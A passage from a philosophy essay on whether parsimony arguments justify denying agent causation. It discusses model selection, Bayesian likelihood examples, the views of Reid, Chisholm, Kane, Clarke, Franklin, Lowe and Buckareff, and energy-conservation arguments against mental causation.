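Sober's other justification concerns prediction. When scientists fit a model to data, they adjust its parameters, such as a, b and c in the equation for a parabola. A model with many parameters can follow every accidental bump in the data, and it then does badly on new data because the bumps will be elsewhere. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for it. One version of his criterion gives each model the score

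ln L − k

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter costs one point, so it is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than that.

Akaike assumed that new data come from the same source as the old and that repeated estimates of a parameter form a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, he proved that his formula gives an unbiased estimate of how accurately a model will predict. Steel (2016), in another review of *Ockham's Razors*, emphasises that this approach doesn't assign probabilities to models. A high score is a reason to use a model for prediction, but a model can predict well without being true.

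Recent work has weakened the connection between few parameters and good predictions. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli et al., 2025) describes a case in which statisticians generated noisy data from a cubic equation and fitted equations of different degrees to it. An equation of degree 1 was too rigid and one of degree 20 overfitted, but one of degree 1,000 predicted about as well as a cubic. This pattern, in which prediction error rises as parameters are added and then falls again, is called double descent. It probably occurs because, when a model has far more parameters than there are data points, the usual fitting methods tend to pick a smooth curve from the many that fit, which makes the model less flexible than its number of parameters suggests.

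Dubova and colleagues also find that simplifying assumptions help only when they are roughly correct. Assuming that an untested drug has no effect may lead to good predictions if most such drugs have none, but assuming that aspirin has no side effects probably won't, because we already know it affects the body in many ways.

A theory can be parsimonious by components, meaning it has few causes or mechanisms, or by constraints, meaning it allows few possible results. The two usually go together, but quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components and still makes extremely precise predictions. Likelihood favours parsimony by constraints, because a theory that allows few results can give a higher probability to the one observed. A physicalist who uses the razor against agent causation wants to remove a component, so whether likelihood supports the removal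 depends on whether agent causation would also make a theory compatible with more possible results.

### An illustration with twenty choices

Suppose Alice chooses between coffee and tea 20 times, and we compare two theories of her choices, both invented for illustration. On theory P, physical causes give coffee a probability of 1/2 each time. On theory A, Alice has an agent's power that gives coffee a fixed but unknown probability q, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

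On theory P, the probability of exactly k coffees is

Pr(k | P) = C(20, k) / 2²⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways of choosing k occasions out of 20. On theory A, we have to average over all the values of q:

Pr(k | A) = ∫₀¹ C(20, k) qᵏ(1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ dq = 1/21

Theory A therefore gives the same probability to every total from 0 to 20, whereas theory P concentrates its probability around 10.

| Coffees out of 20 | Probability on P | Probability on A | Favoured theory |
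|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.048 | P, by 3.7 to 1 |
| 13 | 0.074 | 0.048 | P, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 14 | 0.037 | 0.048 | A, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.048 | A, by 10.3 to 1 |

If Alice takes coffee 10 times, the evidence favours P, although A can also accommodate the result. If she takes it 16 times, the evidence favours A. Simplicity gives P an advantage only when the total falls in the range P predicts. If P were true, the total would be between 7 and 13 in about 88 per cent of such experiments, and the evidence would favour P.

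Akaike's criterion leads to the same conclusion. Theory P has no adjustable parameters and theory A has one. With 10 coffees, the best-fitting value of q is 1/2, so A fits no better than P and scores one point lower because of its parameter. With 16 coffees, the best-fitting value is 0.8, which improves the fit by about 3.9 points and leaves A ahead by 2.9 after the one-point penalty. By either method, P is ahead at 13 coffees and A is ahead at 14.

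The 16 coffees are evidence against the claim that Alice chooses coffee with a probability of 1/2, but they are not evidence of an agent. A physicalist could propose that Alice's brain has a fixed but unknown bias towards coffee or tea. If every bias is equally likely, each total again has a probability of 1/21, and this theory does exactly as well as A.

The figures also depend on the assumption that all values of q are equally likely. If theory A allowed only values between 0.4 and 0.6, 10 coffees would favour P by only about 1.1 to 1. Sober raises a similar doubt about a comparison of Newton's and Einstein's theories. Einstein's general relativity predicts a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory does not fully explain. The astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger compared Einstein's theory with a version of Newton's that had an extra adjustable term, and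 calculated that the shift favoured Einstein's by at least 27 to 1. They assumed that the extra term was as likely to be positive as negative, because there was no reason to expect either. Sober objects that having no reason to favour either possibility does not justify treating them as equally likely. Susan could count the red boats on the lake, but it is unclear what anyone could count to find the probabilities of different values of Newton's extra term or of an agent's power.

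### An agent who makes no difference

Now consider theory F, on which Alice has an agent's power and this power gives coffee a probability of exactly 1/2 every time. Theory F has one more component than theory P but is no more flexible:

Pr(k | F) = Pr(k | P) for every k

To see what follows, we need the rule for combining evidence with what we thought beforehand. Bayes's theorem implies that

Pr(P | E) / Pr(F | E) = [Pr(E | P) / Pr(E | F)] × [Pr(P) / Pr(F)]

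where E is the evidence. The last ratio contains the prior probabilities, which are the probabilities of the theories before we take E into account. Evidence can overcome a low prior probability. In one of Sober's examples, one person in a thousand has tuberculosis, and a test comes out positive for 96 per cent of people with the disease and 2 per cent of people without it. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 48. After one, the patient still has only about a 5 per cent chance of having tuberculosis, but after two, the chance is about 70 per cent.

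Each result multiplies the odds between P and F by 1, so even a million of Alice's choices would bring us no closer to knowing which theory is true. We can favor one over the other only if their prior probabilities differ.

How the probabilities of P and F compare depends on what P includes. If P includes no claims about agents, then F is P with a further claim added, so F cannot be more probable than P. If P includes the claim that Alice has no agent-causal power, then P and F are rivals, and the inequality behind the razor of silence does not apply. The physicalist then needs some other reason to think F is less probable.

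Doctors can get prior probabilities from statistics. They suspect a cold before a rare disease with the same symptoms because colds are more common. We have no statistics on how often beings like Alice have an agent's power. Velasco still thinks that superfluous entities have a low prior probability, and that any good explanation of why they do would be a version of Occam's razor. On this view, parsimony is a basic principle of reasoning that needs no further justification. Sober doubts that anyone can justify prior probabilities of this kind.

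One argument for a low probability relies on the number of rival hypotheses rather than treating parsimony as basic. If something other than physical causes settles what Alice chooses, it might be Alice, her guardian angel or some other spirit. Each of these hypotheses can match the data as well as F does. If only one of the candidates can settle the choice, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most one can be above a half. Unless we have some reason to favour Alice, her probability should be small. An agent-causalist will answer that we do have a reason, because it seems to Alice that she settles the choice and it does not seem to her that an angel does. So the physicalist's case for denial, like the case for silence, depends on premise 4.

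Another defence of the razor does not rely on prior probabilities. The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that people who stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence will reach the truth more efficiently than people who add needless complications, whether or not the truth is simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi favours this idea in *Occam's Razor* (2016), because he thinks experience contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He admits that Kelly and his collaborators have had to define "complexity" and "faster" in ways that are not entirely convincing. The defence also works only if later evidence can correct a mistaken choice, and no evidence will correct someone who wrongly prefers P to F.

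### Does the razor work in philosophy?

Philosophers often defend their use of the razor by noting that scientists use it too. Huemer concludes that this defense is inadequate, because none of his four explanations of why the razor works in science carries over to typical philosophical disputes. His main examples are the disputes over physicalism about the mind and over universals. Realists about universals believe that all red things share a single entity, redness, while nominalists believe only in the red things.

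Nominalism is more parsimonious than realism, but Huemer argues that this gives us no reason to believe it. Philosophers have no record of agreed discoveries comparable to scientists'. Realism and nominalism are two answers to one question, not steps in an endless series, and there is no obvious way to group them with other theories so that the complex ones outnumber the simple ones. Nor does nominalism have a higher likelihood. Whatever resemblances we find between things, a realist can posit universals to match, and a nominalist can accept the resemblances as they are. Nominalism would be refuted if it couldn't accommodate them, but since it can, it rules out no more possible observations than realism does.

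Theories P and F are related in the same way, so Huemer's doubt applies fully to them. It does not apply to P and A, because an experiment could in principle test their different predictions. An agent-causalist can therefore protect agent causation from simplicity arguments based on likelihood by making it compatible with whatever physicists discover. But then no observation could support it over physicalism, and the agent-causalist would need some other reason to believe it.

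Huemer's doubt does not affect the razor of silence either. He asks whether a theory with fewer entities is more likely to be true than a rival with more, and someone who merely declines to assert that agent causation exists has not proposed a rival theory.

Sober takes a more favourable view of the razor in philosophy. *Parsimony in philosophy* (Sober, 2015) considers the principle that we should judge philosophical theories by the same criteria as scientific ones. Sober thinks parsimony matters in science only where particular assumptions about causes or predictions are true, so applying the principle means checking whether those assumptions hold for each philosophical argument from parsimony. He thinks they do for a few well-known arguments, including one for identifying mental states with brain states.

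Lange (2022) groups Sober with Huemer because both reach negative conclusions about many philosophical uses of the razor, though he notes that Sober is more cautious. They also agree that parsimony needs a justification in terms of something else. But Huemer thinks we may reject a typical philosophical appeal to simplicity until its defender explains why simplicity matters there, whereas Sober examines the cases one by one. This difference matters little here, because a physicalist who wants to deny agent causation has to give that explanation either way.

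McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, gives a further reason to doubt that the razor's success in science helps philosophers. He argues that scientists have good evidence for parsimony mainly because their data are noisy and complex models overfit the noise. Philosophers' data consist largely of intuitions, and when intuitions are wrong, they tend to be biased rather than noisy. Drawing a smooth line through the readings from bathroom scales makes sense if the readings vary at random, but if the scales always show two kilograms too much, the line will be two kilograms too high as well.

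Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, treats overfitting as a danger in philosophy. Philosophers may complicate their theories to fit mistaken judgements. But to avoid this, they have to find out which judgements are mistaken, and a preference for simple theories will not identify them if everyone makes the same mistake.

We have the impression that we settle our own choices. If that impression is wrong, it is probably wrong in much the same way for nearly everyone, like a scale that always reads too high. A physicalist who thinks the impression misleads us must explain how it does so. The fact that a world without agent causation would be simpler does not explain this.

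## What agent causation is, and whether it is an extra kind of cause

Premise 2 of the argument from parsimony is that agent causation would be a cause over and above physical causes. This is true only on some accounts of agent causation. Some people who believe in it think that people cause things in a way that nothing else in nature does. Others think that every cause is a persisting thing, whether or not it is a person.

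### Reid and Chisholm

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the classic statement of agent causation in 1788. He defines a moral agent's liberty in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* as "a power over the determinations of his own will". Alice takes coffee freely if she had the power to will this or not to will it, but not if her willing it followed necessarily from something involuntary, such as a craving she could not help.

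In a passage that Buckareff quotes in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, Reid reserves the word "cause" for a being that produces a change by its own active power. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he thought that only beings with will and understanding could be agents in this sense. On this view, a flood does not, strictly speaking, cause a dam to burst, and causation by events needs a special explanation, rather than causation by agents.

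Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argues that moral responsibility requires agent causation. He imagines a man who shoots another. If beliefs and desires for which the man was not responsible caused him to shoot, he could no more have stopped himself than a badly built dam could have held back a flood. If nothing caused the shooting, nobody was responsible for it. So if the man was responsible, at least one event involved in his act had a cause that was not an event, and Chisholm thinks this cause can only have been the man himself.

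Chisholm illustrates the idea with Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The hand's motion causes the staff's motion, which causes the stone's. Chisholm calls this causation by events "transeunt causation". He accepts that muscles move the hand and that events in the brain move the muscles. But he thinks that the man caused one of these events, probably one in his brain, and that no other event caused it. He calls causation by an agent "immanent causation".

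The man need not know that he has a brain to cause an event in it. When he picks up the staff, he also makes air particles move, and he may not know about those either. The two cases differ in that the brain event causes the staff's motion, which in turn causes the air to move.

Chisholm admits that on his view there can be "no science of man" in one strict sense. Our desires may often leave us no choice, but at times we can rise above them, so there can be no law that a person with given beliefs and desires will always act in a particular way.

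Chisholm takes causation among inanimate things to be a relation between events, so he accepts two kinds of cause, which makes his version easy to attack with Occam's razor. He defends it by arguing that causation by events is no clearer than causation by agents. Following Reid, he suggests that we get the idea of a cause from experience of our own power to produce effects, so that we understand causation by events (transeunt causation) only because we understand causation by agents (immanent causation). Even if he is right about where we get the idea, this is weak evidence about what causes there are, because the way we learn an idea need not show what it is about, as when children learn arithmetic by counting on their fingers.

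### What Alice's reasons do

If Alice herself causes her decision, her desire for coffee must still help explain it. Timothy O'Connor holds that people have an emergent power to form intentions, which arises from the physical organisation of the brain and body but is more than the sum of what their parts can do. As Buckareff explains the theory, Alice's reasons structure this power without triggering it. The probability that she will cause an intention to take coffee is always above 0 and below 1, and it changes as she gets thirstier or smells the coffee. But only Alice causes the intention. Her reason explains it by giving its purpose, such as staying awake.

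Randolph Clarke worked out a version in which Alice and her reasons cause the decision together, but he did not endorse it. Franklin notes that Clarke concluded, without great confidence, that agent causation is impossible. Pereboom has also developed the theory and, according to Franklin, thinks agent causation is possible but denies on empirical grounds that it exists.

Clarke's version shows most clearly what the razor would remove. It takes an event-causal libertarian's account of the decision, with all its reasons and probabilities, and adds Alice as a further cause. O'Connor's version changes that account more, by replacing Alice's reasons with Alice herself as the cause of the intention.

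### The disappearing agent

Pereboom argues that libertarians need this further cause. If only events cause Alice's decision and those events leave it open, nothing settles what she decides, so she lacks the control needed to deserve praise or blame. He calls this the disappearing agent objection.

Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, traces the phrase "disappearing agents" to a 1992 paper by David Velleman. Velleman complained that in the standard causal account of action, the person "serves merely as the arena" for psychological and physiological events. He suggested that a further desire, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the role we ordinarily give to the agent, and he did not propose a new kind of cause.

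Clarke's reply to Pereboom starts from the ordinary meaning of "settle", which is to resolve a question conclusively. Suppose Alice decides on coffee at noon. Nothing before noon settled whether she would, but once she has decided, the question is resolved, so she settled it by deciding. Event-causal libertarians accept that people make decisions, so they can also accept that people settle which decisions they make.

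Pereboom has said that Alice settles the matter only if she agent-causes her decision. Clarke answers that event-causal libertarians can accept that people cause things. They deny only that this causation is fundamental, because they think a person's causing something consists in events causing it. Pereboom could stipulate that settling requires fundamental causation by the agent, but then his opponents would have no reason to accept that free will requires settling.

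Clarke also constructs a better argument on Pereboom's behalf. If Alice's causing something consists in her reasons' causing it, it seems she can settle what she decides only if her reasons settle it. Her reasons left it open, so she does not settle it. Clarke rejects the first step. He suggests that an event-causal libertarian should think of the decision as her reasons' causing an intention, rather than as something her reasons cause. Her reasons could have been present without causing that intention, so they do not settle what she decides. The decision itself settles it, and Alice makes the decision.

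This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "settle", but it may not satisfy Pereboom. In the same sense, a radioactive atom settles whether it will decay by decaying. Alice differs from the atom in having reasons, but the objection began from the fact that her reasons left the matter open. Pereboom wants her to contribute something more. He holds that she must have a causal power of a different sort from those of physical events, that her exercise of it must be distinct from anything those events do, and that laws of nature must not govern it. (He also thinks it would be a wild coincidence if choices made in this way always fitted the physical probabilities.)

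Such a power might not help, because the luck objection would remain. Pereboom thinks he can answer the objection, but Clarke points out that Pereboom needs a further argument to do so.

### Kane's rule

Robert Kane, one of the best-known event-causal libertarians, rejects agent causation for reasons of parsimony. In *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, he recalls that his mentor Wilfrid Sellars challenged him in the 1960s to reconcile libertarian free will with modern science. At the time, most philosophers assumed that a libertarian had to believe in immaterial minds, prime movers or something equally mysterious, which P. F. Strawson had called "panicky metaphysics".

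According to Kane, as quoted in Langara College's lecture slides *9 Libertarianism* (2016), libertarians see that indeterminism leaves open which way a person will choose, so they postulate an "extra factor", a special kind of agency or causation, to explain why the person goes one way or the other. In *Précis of the significance of free will*, Kane (2000) says he aims to defend libertarianism without "obscure or mysterious forms of agency or causation". He turned this aim into a rule that libertarians should not appeal to kinds of entity that other accounts of free agency do not also need.

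Compatibilists need desires, beliefs, intentions and efforts, so a libertarian may use them too. Most compatibilists do not need to treat a person as an irreducible cause. In effect, the rule allows a libertarian to add only that some of the ordinary causes of a choice do not determine it.

Kane's rule is narrower than the physicalist's razor. A physicalist asks what we need in order to explain anything, whereas Kane asks what a theory of free will needs, and judges that by what rival theories need. But he doesn't rely on causal closure, so an agent-causalist could not answer him by finding a gap in physics.

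Instead of an extra factor, Kane proposes a condition he calls ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive for it. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he said he could do no other. Kane thinks that even if Luther's character literally left him no alternative, he could still have been ultimately responsible, provided he had formed that character through earlier choices. But if those choices also had sufficient causes, he would have to be responsible for those causes too, and so on without end. Some choices must therefore have no sufficient cause, and Kane calls these self-forming actions.

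Indeterminism is not enough to make an action free, and Kane shows this with an example. He means to press the button for coffee without cream, but a chance event in his brain makes him press the one for coffee with cream. The action is undetermined and he could have done otherwise, yet he does not press the button freely. In a self-forming action, a person must be able to act either way voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons, and she makes one set of reasons prevail by choosing.

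Agent-causalists reply that this still leaves out what matters most. O'Connor, quoted by Franklin, objects that event-causal libertarians try to secure greater control "by an absence", the absence of determinism. A compatibilist could accept all of Kane's account of how people form their characters except the requirement that some choices be undetermined. If people lack free will on the compatibilist's version, it is hard to see how removing a cause could give it to them. Botham, in *Free Will: Agent-Causation Revisited*, argues that Kane's theory does not make people the ultimate sources of their actions and that only agent causation does.

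An agent-causalist can also question the rule itself. Libertarians think that compatibilists have left out something that free will requires, so it is odd to let compatibilists decide what a libertarian may include. The rule is more reasonable as advice to try first to explain free will using only what compatibilists accept. If Botham is right that this fails, a libertarian has a reason to add agent causation, although a free-will sceptic would see a reason to give up on libertarian free will. Kane himself may have moved closer to his opponents. Clarke notes that Kane, in some of his later work, seems to treat causation by agents and causation by events as equally fundamental.

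### Do compatibilists need it too?

Franklin argues that any good reason to believe in agent causation is also a reason for compatibilists to believe in it. If compatibilists need agent causation too, a libertarian who appeals to it does not break Kane's rule.

Franklin begins with what he calls the standard argument, which says that libertarians should accept agent causation because compatibilism is false, event-causal libertarianism gives people no more control than compatibilism does, and agent causation gives them more. He objects that this argument works only if nobody could agent-cause anything in a deterministic world. He imagines Jones, a school-leaver choosing between Yale and Harvard. O'Connor would allow that Jones's motives might make it 70 per cent probable that he will agent-cause a decision to go to Yale. Franklin sees no reason why stronger motives could not make it 100 per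 cent.

O'Connor argues that nothing can cause an agent's causing something. A lit fuse causes dynamite to shatter a rock by causing the first event in the sequence, the release of hot gas, which then causes the rest. But when Jones causes a decision, the first item in the sequence is Jones, and a person is not the sort of thing that can be an effect. Franklin replies that this rules out only one way of causing a complex event, and that Jones's motives might cause his causing the decision in some other way.

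If so, compatibilists can believe in agent causation too, and their version differs from the libertarian one only in not requiring indeterminism. Libertarians who say that indeterminism adds no control cannot say that their version gives people more control than the compatibilist one.

Franklin thinks the real case for agent causation is what he calls the It Ain't Me Argument. A thief standing in front of a church poor box badly needs the money, but he remembers promising his dying mother to live a good life. To determine for himself what he does, he has to judge between these motives and decide. But he is not identical to either motive, or to all his mental states together. So if only his mental states cause the decision, he does not determine it himself. The argument does not depend on whether determinism is true.

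There are two ways to resist the argument. Followers of Hume hold that a person just is a collection of mental states. Others, including Velleman, hold that certain states can stand in for a person, so that when those states judge between the thief's motives, the thief is judging between them. Franklin thinks both positions face serious objections, but the second at least shows that the argument needs more support. An orchestra can play a symphony although only its members make sound. The orchestra is not identical to its present members, since it can survive their leaving. A reductionist can say that the thief determines his decision in a similar way.

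If Franklin's argument succeeds, it would therefore answer Kane, who judges agent causation by whether other accounts of free agency need it. It would not by itself answer the physicalist, who can reply that compatibilists have merely found their own use for an unnecessary cause. Franklin concludes only that if anyone should believe in agent causation, everyone should; he does not claim that it exists.

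### Two causes of one action

Markosian (1999) also argues conditionally in *A Compatibilist Version of the Theory of Agent Causation*. He assumes that people agent-cause some of their actions and asks which version of the theory is most plausible. On the traditional version, an action is free only if its agent causes it and no event outside the agent does. Markosian argues against the second requirement.

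Markosian starts with a dunking machine at a fair. Kyra and Manon each throw a ball, the balls hit the target at the same moment, and Haley falls into the water. Kyra is responsible for this even though Manon's throw also caused it. Markosian then describes a dinner at which Yasmine asks Imran to pass the salt. Imran has good manners, so he agent-causes himself to pass it. Yasmine's request is also a cause, since he would not have passed the salt without it. Markosian thinks that if agent causation exists, Imran is still responsible for passing the salt.

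Markosian goes on to defend a fully compatibilist theory. The critique *Defeating the Whole Purpose* summarises it as the view that an action is free if and only if its agent deterministically causes it. In *Agent causation as the solution to all the compatibilist's problems*, Markosian argues that this theory helps compatibilists answer several standard objections, including that it is unfair to blame people for actions determined by forces outside their control. If the agent is also a cause of the action, a compatibilist can cite this as a reason for holding the agent responsible.

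The cases show that an action can have two causes without its agent losing responsibility, but not that actions like Imran's do have two. At the fair, anyone can see both balls and find out what each would have done without the other. At the dinner, we know about the request and could in principle learn what happened in Imran's brain after he heard it, but we have no similar way to check whether Imran himself was a further cause. A physicalist can accept everything Markosian says about responsibility and still ask for evidence of the second cause.

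Markosian also denies that agent causation requires a soul. If a person with a non-physical part could cause an event, he sees no reason why a wholly physical person could not do the same. This matters for premise 2, because if Alice is physical, anything she causes has a physical cause. The physicalist therefore has to object that Alice's causing something would be over and above what her parts and their states cause, not just that agent causation is non-physical.

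### Are all causes persisting things?

Alice drops sugar into her coffee, and the coffee dissolves it. On the event-causal view, this consists in the sugar's entering the coffee causing it to dissolve. In general,

a thing caused an event = some event involving that thing caused the event.

E. J. Lowe held that "all causation is fundamentally substance causation", and he reversed the explanation. As Clarke sets out his proposal,

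one event caused another = some thing, by acting in a certain way, caused some thing to act in a certain way.

According to Lowe, the coffee caused the sugar to dissolve by surrounding it, and saying that one event caused another is a way of reporting this. If he is right, we don't need to posit causation by events as a basic kind, and Occam's razor should remove that posit rather than agent causation.

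We can translate talk of things into talk of events and vice versa, so translation cannot decide between these views. Lowe's supporters usually appeal to powers. They argue that to cause something is to exercise a power, and that the coffee is the cause because it has the power to dissolve sugar, while the event of the sugar going in does not. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum accept that causes work through powers but conclude that the properties do the causing. Kuykendall (2019), in *Powerful Substances Because of Powerless Powers*, argues that this dispute depends on whether a power is itself powerful. If the power to dissolve sugar does not itself have that power, then only the coffee has it, and Kuykendall thinks this favours causation by things.

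Whittle (2016), in *A Defense of Substance Causation*, complains that philosophers often reject substance causation by default and owe us an argument for doing so. This complaint is fair against a physicalist who assumes that events are the normal causes and people would be a strange addition. Clarke reports that until recently few philosophers accepted fundamental causation by things, and that most of those who did accepted it only for human agency or free will. A growing number now accept it throughout nature, often for reasons unconnected with free will. Some are pluralists, who count things, events, properties and facts all as basic causes.

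But agent causation explains less about freedom if it is just an ordinary kind of causation. Clarke observes that if the argument for causation by people is an argument for causation by things in general, a "disappearing solvent objection" should work just as well. On Lowe's view, coffee is as genuine a cause as Alice, but it has no free will, so whatever makes her free must lie in the kind of power she has.

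### Alice and her powers

Buckareff argues that even a philosophy that treats causal powers as real leaves no room for irreducible agent causation. Like O'Connor, he accepts that things have properties and that some of these properties are causal powers. When salt meets water, the salt's power to dissolve and the water's power to dissolve it work together to produce brine. Similarly, Alice can cause an intention only because she has certain powers, including her reasons and whatever power she has to form intentions. Buckareff concludes that her intention is the result of these powers working together.

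Buckareff defends this with a version of an exclusion principle from Jaegwon Kim. The principle says that if one thing produces an effect, nothing distinct from it also produces that effect, unless the two are independent causes and each would have been enough on its own. Alice could not produce an intention without her powers, so she and her powers are not independent causes in the way that two people throwing balls at a target are. Buckareff infers that her powers alone produce the intention.

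An agent-causalist will say that this treats powers as if they were agents themselves. A knife cuts bread because it is sharp, but the knife does the cutting, not its sharpness. Buckareff answers a reply of this kind with the philosopher C. B. Martin's remark that a thing produces a particular effect only in virtue of some of its properties, as the knife cuts in virtue of its sharpness and not its colour. The agent-causalist can accept this too, since a property can explain how a thing causes something without being a second cause. If the knife and its sharpness are not competing causes, the exclusion principle does not require us to choose between them.

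Buckareff's other argument borrows an objection from Clarke. If events cause most things but people cause some, causation works in two very different ways. O'Connor replies that powers already vary in their basic types, so we should not expect them all to work alike. Buckareff thinks this reply is too weak, because variety among powers is no reason to believe in a difference this deep. His objection seems right against someone who thinks only people are basic causes, but it has no force against Lowe, because causation on Lowe's view is as unified as it is for someone who thinks only events are causes.

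Buckareff reduces Alice's causing to that of her powers, including the power to form intentions that O'Connor posits. If that power is real and irreducible, replacing "Alice caused it" with "her power caused it" leaves the world just as complicated as before. A physicalist must also reduce Alice's powers to those of the neurons and other parts that make her up. Buckareff notes that an event-causal theorist can treat the power to form intentions as derived from more basic ones, such as the capacity to respond to reasons, but his argument doesn't show that it is derived. He also concedes that the dispute is partly empirical, so philosophers cannot settle it by reasoning alone.

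### What the razor would remove

Suppose first that Alice's causing her decision is just her reasons causing it. Then agent causation is not an extra kind of cause, so Occam's razor has nothing to remove. Kane accepts this kind of causation by agents, and Clarke remarks that in this relaxed sense "we may all claim to be agent-causalists". But Reid and Chisholm did not mean this by agent causation, and the argument from parsimony is not about this sense of the term.

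On Chisholm's view, events cause everything except what agents cause, so premise 2 is true as it stands and the parsimony charge applies in full. Franklin points out that this view doesn't have to posit two kinds of causing, since events and people could stand in the same relation to what they cause. This makes the addition smaller, but the theory still has a basic kind of cause that it needs only for people. Clarke thinks that if all other causation is fundamentally by events, there is a strong presumption that causation by people is too.

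A pluralist counts things, properties and facts as causes, as well as events, so people are not an exception. Someone who thinks that only events are causes has a simpler theory. If that simplicity matters, it counts against pluralism about floods and solvents as much as about people, and free will is only a small part of the dispute.

Lowe and his event-causal opponents each believe in just one basic kind of cause, and both sides already believe in people. Neither theory is simpler, whether we count kinds of cause or, as Schaffer recommends, only what is fundamental. So if premise 2 means that agent causation is an extra kind of cause, Lowe can reject it.

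However, the physicalist can restate the premise, because Alice's neurons are also persisting things and, on Lowe's view, they are causes. If her causing a decision consists in her neurons and other parts causing it, Alice is no more an addition to her parts than a wrecking ball is to its atoms. This would technically be agent causation, since neurons are not events, but it would not help a libertarian who was moved by Pereboom's argument. If her neurons leave it 50 per cent probable that she will decide on coffee, we can still ask what settles whether she does, just as we did when only events were causes.

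If it does not, then Alice has a power that her parts lack even when they act together. O'Connor's emergent power and the power that Pereboom thinks free will would require are both of this sort. Such a power is an addition whatever we think about causation in general. On Lowe's view, agent causation is not a new kind of cause, but a libertarian who wants Alice to settle what her parts leave open still has to add a new power. Adding one can be justified, since physicists also posit basic powers, such as electric charge, when they cannot explain how things behave without them. The agent-causalist therefore needs something for the power to explain, and the most obvious place to look is in the movements of Alice's body.

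## Whether physics leaves anything for an agent to cause

Premise 3 of the argument from parsimony is that physics accounts for the movements of human bodies without agent causation. Nobody can calculate how Alice's hand will move, so physicalists defend this premise by appealing to causal closure. Much of the dispute is about whether laboratory evidence, most of which comes from studying inanimate matter, also applies to the brain of someone making a choice.

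### What causal closure means

Let S be the complete physical state of Alice and her surroundings just before she chooses, including every particle and field, and let C be the movement of her hand towards the coffee. If closure is true, S and the laws of physics fix the probability of C:

Pr(C | S) = q

If determinism is true, q is always 0 or 1; otherwise it can also lie in between. Either way, someone who knew S could not improve the prediction by learning any non-physical fact about Alice as she was before the movement.

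The words "before the movement" matter because if Alice agent-causes C, the probability of C given that she agent-causes it is 1. We can't use this to predict C, since we would have to know that C happened before we could know that she caused it. An agent-causalist can therefore accept that physical causes fix q and add that when q is between 0 and 1, Alice settles what happens. This form of closure limits what an agent could do but doesn't rule out agent causation.

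Gabbani (2013) quotes three other versions, which vary in strength. In Jaegwon Kim's version, we never leave the physical domain, however far we trace the causes and effects of a physical event. This would exclude a non-physical agent even if she left every probability unchanged. In Barbara Montero's version, every physical phenomenon that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause, which leaves open what happens when there is no sufficient cause. In David Papineau's version, which is closest to the formula above, prior physical events determine all physical events or their chances.

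Experiments measure how often things happen, so they can support Papineau's version, but they cannot show that nothing non-physical helps produce those frequencies, as Kim's version requires. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that a non-physical mind could emerge from the brain and act on it without violating even the strongest plausible version of closure. But a physicalist who uses Occam's razor doesn't need Kim's version. If physical causes fix the chances, he can use the razor to reject any further cause as unnecessary.

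### Conservation of energy

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* considers whether closure follows deductively from established physics. The best-known argument that it does starts from the conservation of energy, and a version of it goes back to Leibniz. If a non-physical mind moved the body, it would change the amount of energy in the physical world. That amount never changes, so no such mind moves the body.

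Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, first restate the argument so that it concerns only brains, since cosmologists doubt that the total energy of the universe can be defined. A brain constantly exchanges energy with the rest of the body, so conservation means that any change in the brain's energy equals the amount crossing its boundary. In the same way, if nobody is born or dies in a room, the number of people in it changes only when someone comes in or goes out.

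They then argue that conservation cannot support the argument. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem connecting conservation laws with symmetries. It implies that a system's energy is conserved if the equations for the system are the same at all times, and a converse theorem shows that energy is not conserved if the equations change. Suppose Alice's soul acts on her neurons at noon but not at midnight. The equations for her brain then depend on the time, so we have no physical reason to expect its energy to be conserved.

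Cucu and Pitts illustrate this with a proposal by Lowe, who suggested that the mind might act by altering the constants of physics and hoped that this would leave conservation intact. They test the idea on a simple field φ spread along a line, which obeys the equation

∂²φ/∂t² = ∂²φ/∂x² − kφ

where t is time, x is position and k is normally constant. If ρ is the energy at each point and j is the flow of energy, it follows that

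∂ρ/∂t + ∂j/∂x = ½φ² ∂k/∂t

The left-hand side is the rate at which energy appears at a point without having flowed in from elsewhere. If k is constant, the right-hand side is zero and energy is conserved. If a mind changes k, energy appears or disappears at that place and time, so Lowe's proposal fails. But energy is still conserved wherever k stays constant, so a soul that acted only in Alice's brain would not disturb the results of an experiment next door.

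Energy conservation holds only where nothing outside the physical system acts on it, so we cannot use it to prove that nothing does. Anyone who assumes that energy conservation holds exactly in Alice's brain has already assumed that no soul acts there. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) makes the same criticism of the conservation argument as used from Leibniz to Daniel Dennett, and adds that philosophers of physics already knew about the problem.

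This criticism seems right, but it doesn't refute a weaker argument. Physicists have found that energy is conserved wherever they have checked, and we usually expect such a pattern to continue. Cucu and Pitts agree that without some reason for an exception, refusing to extend conservation to the brain would be like thinking that it holds everywhere except on Venus. But they think the arguments for dualism give dualists such a reason. They conclude that a good objection to dualism has to come from studying brains.

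An agent who only settled what physics left open might not affect energy. Suppose a quantum event in Alice's brain has two possible outcomes with the same energy, one leading to coffee and the other to tea. She could settle which occurred without adding or removing energy, so even a successful argument from energy conservation would not rule this out.

### The search for special forces

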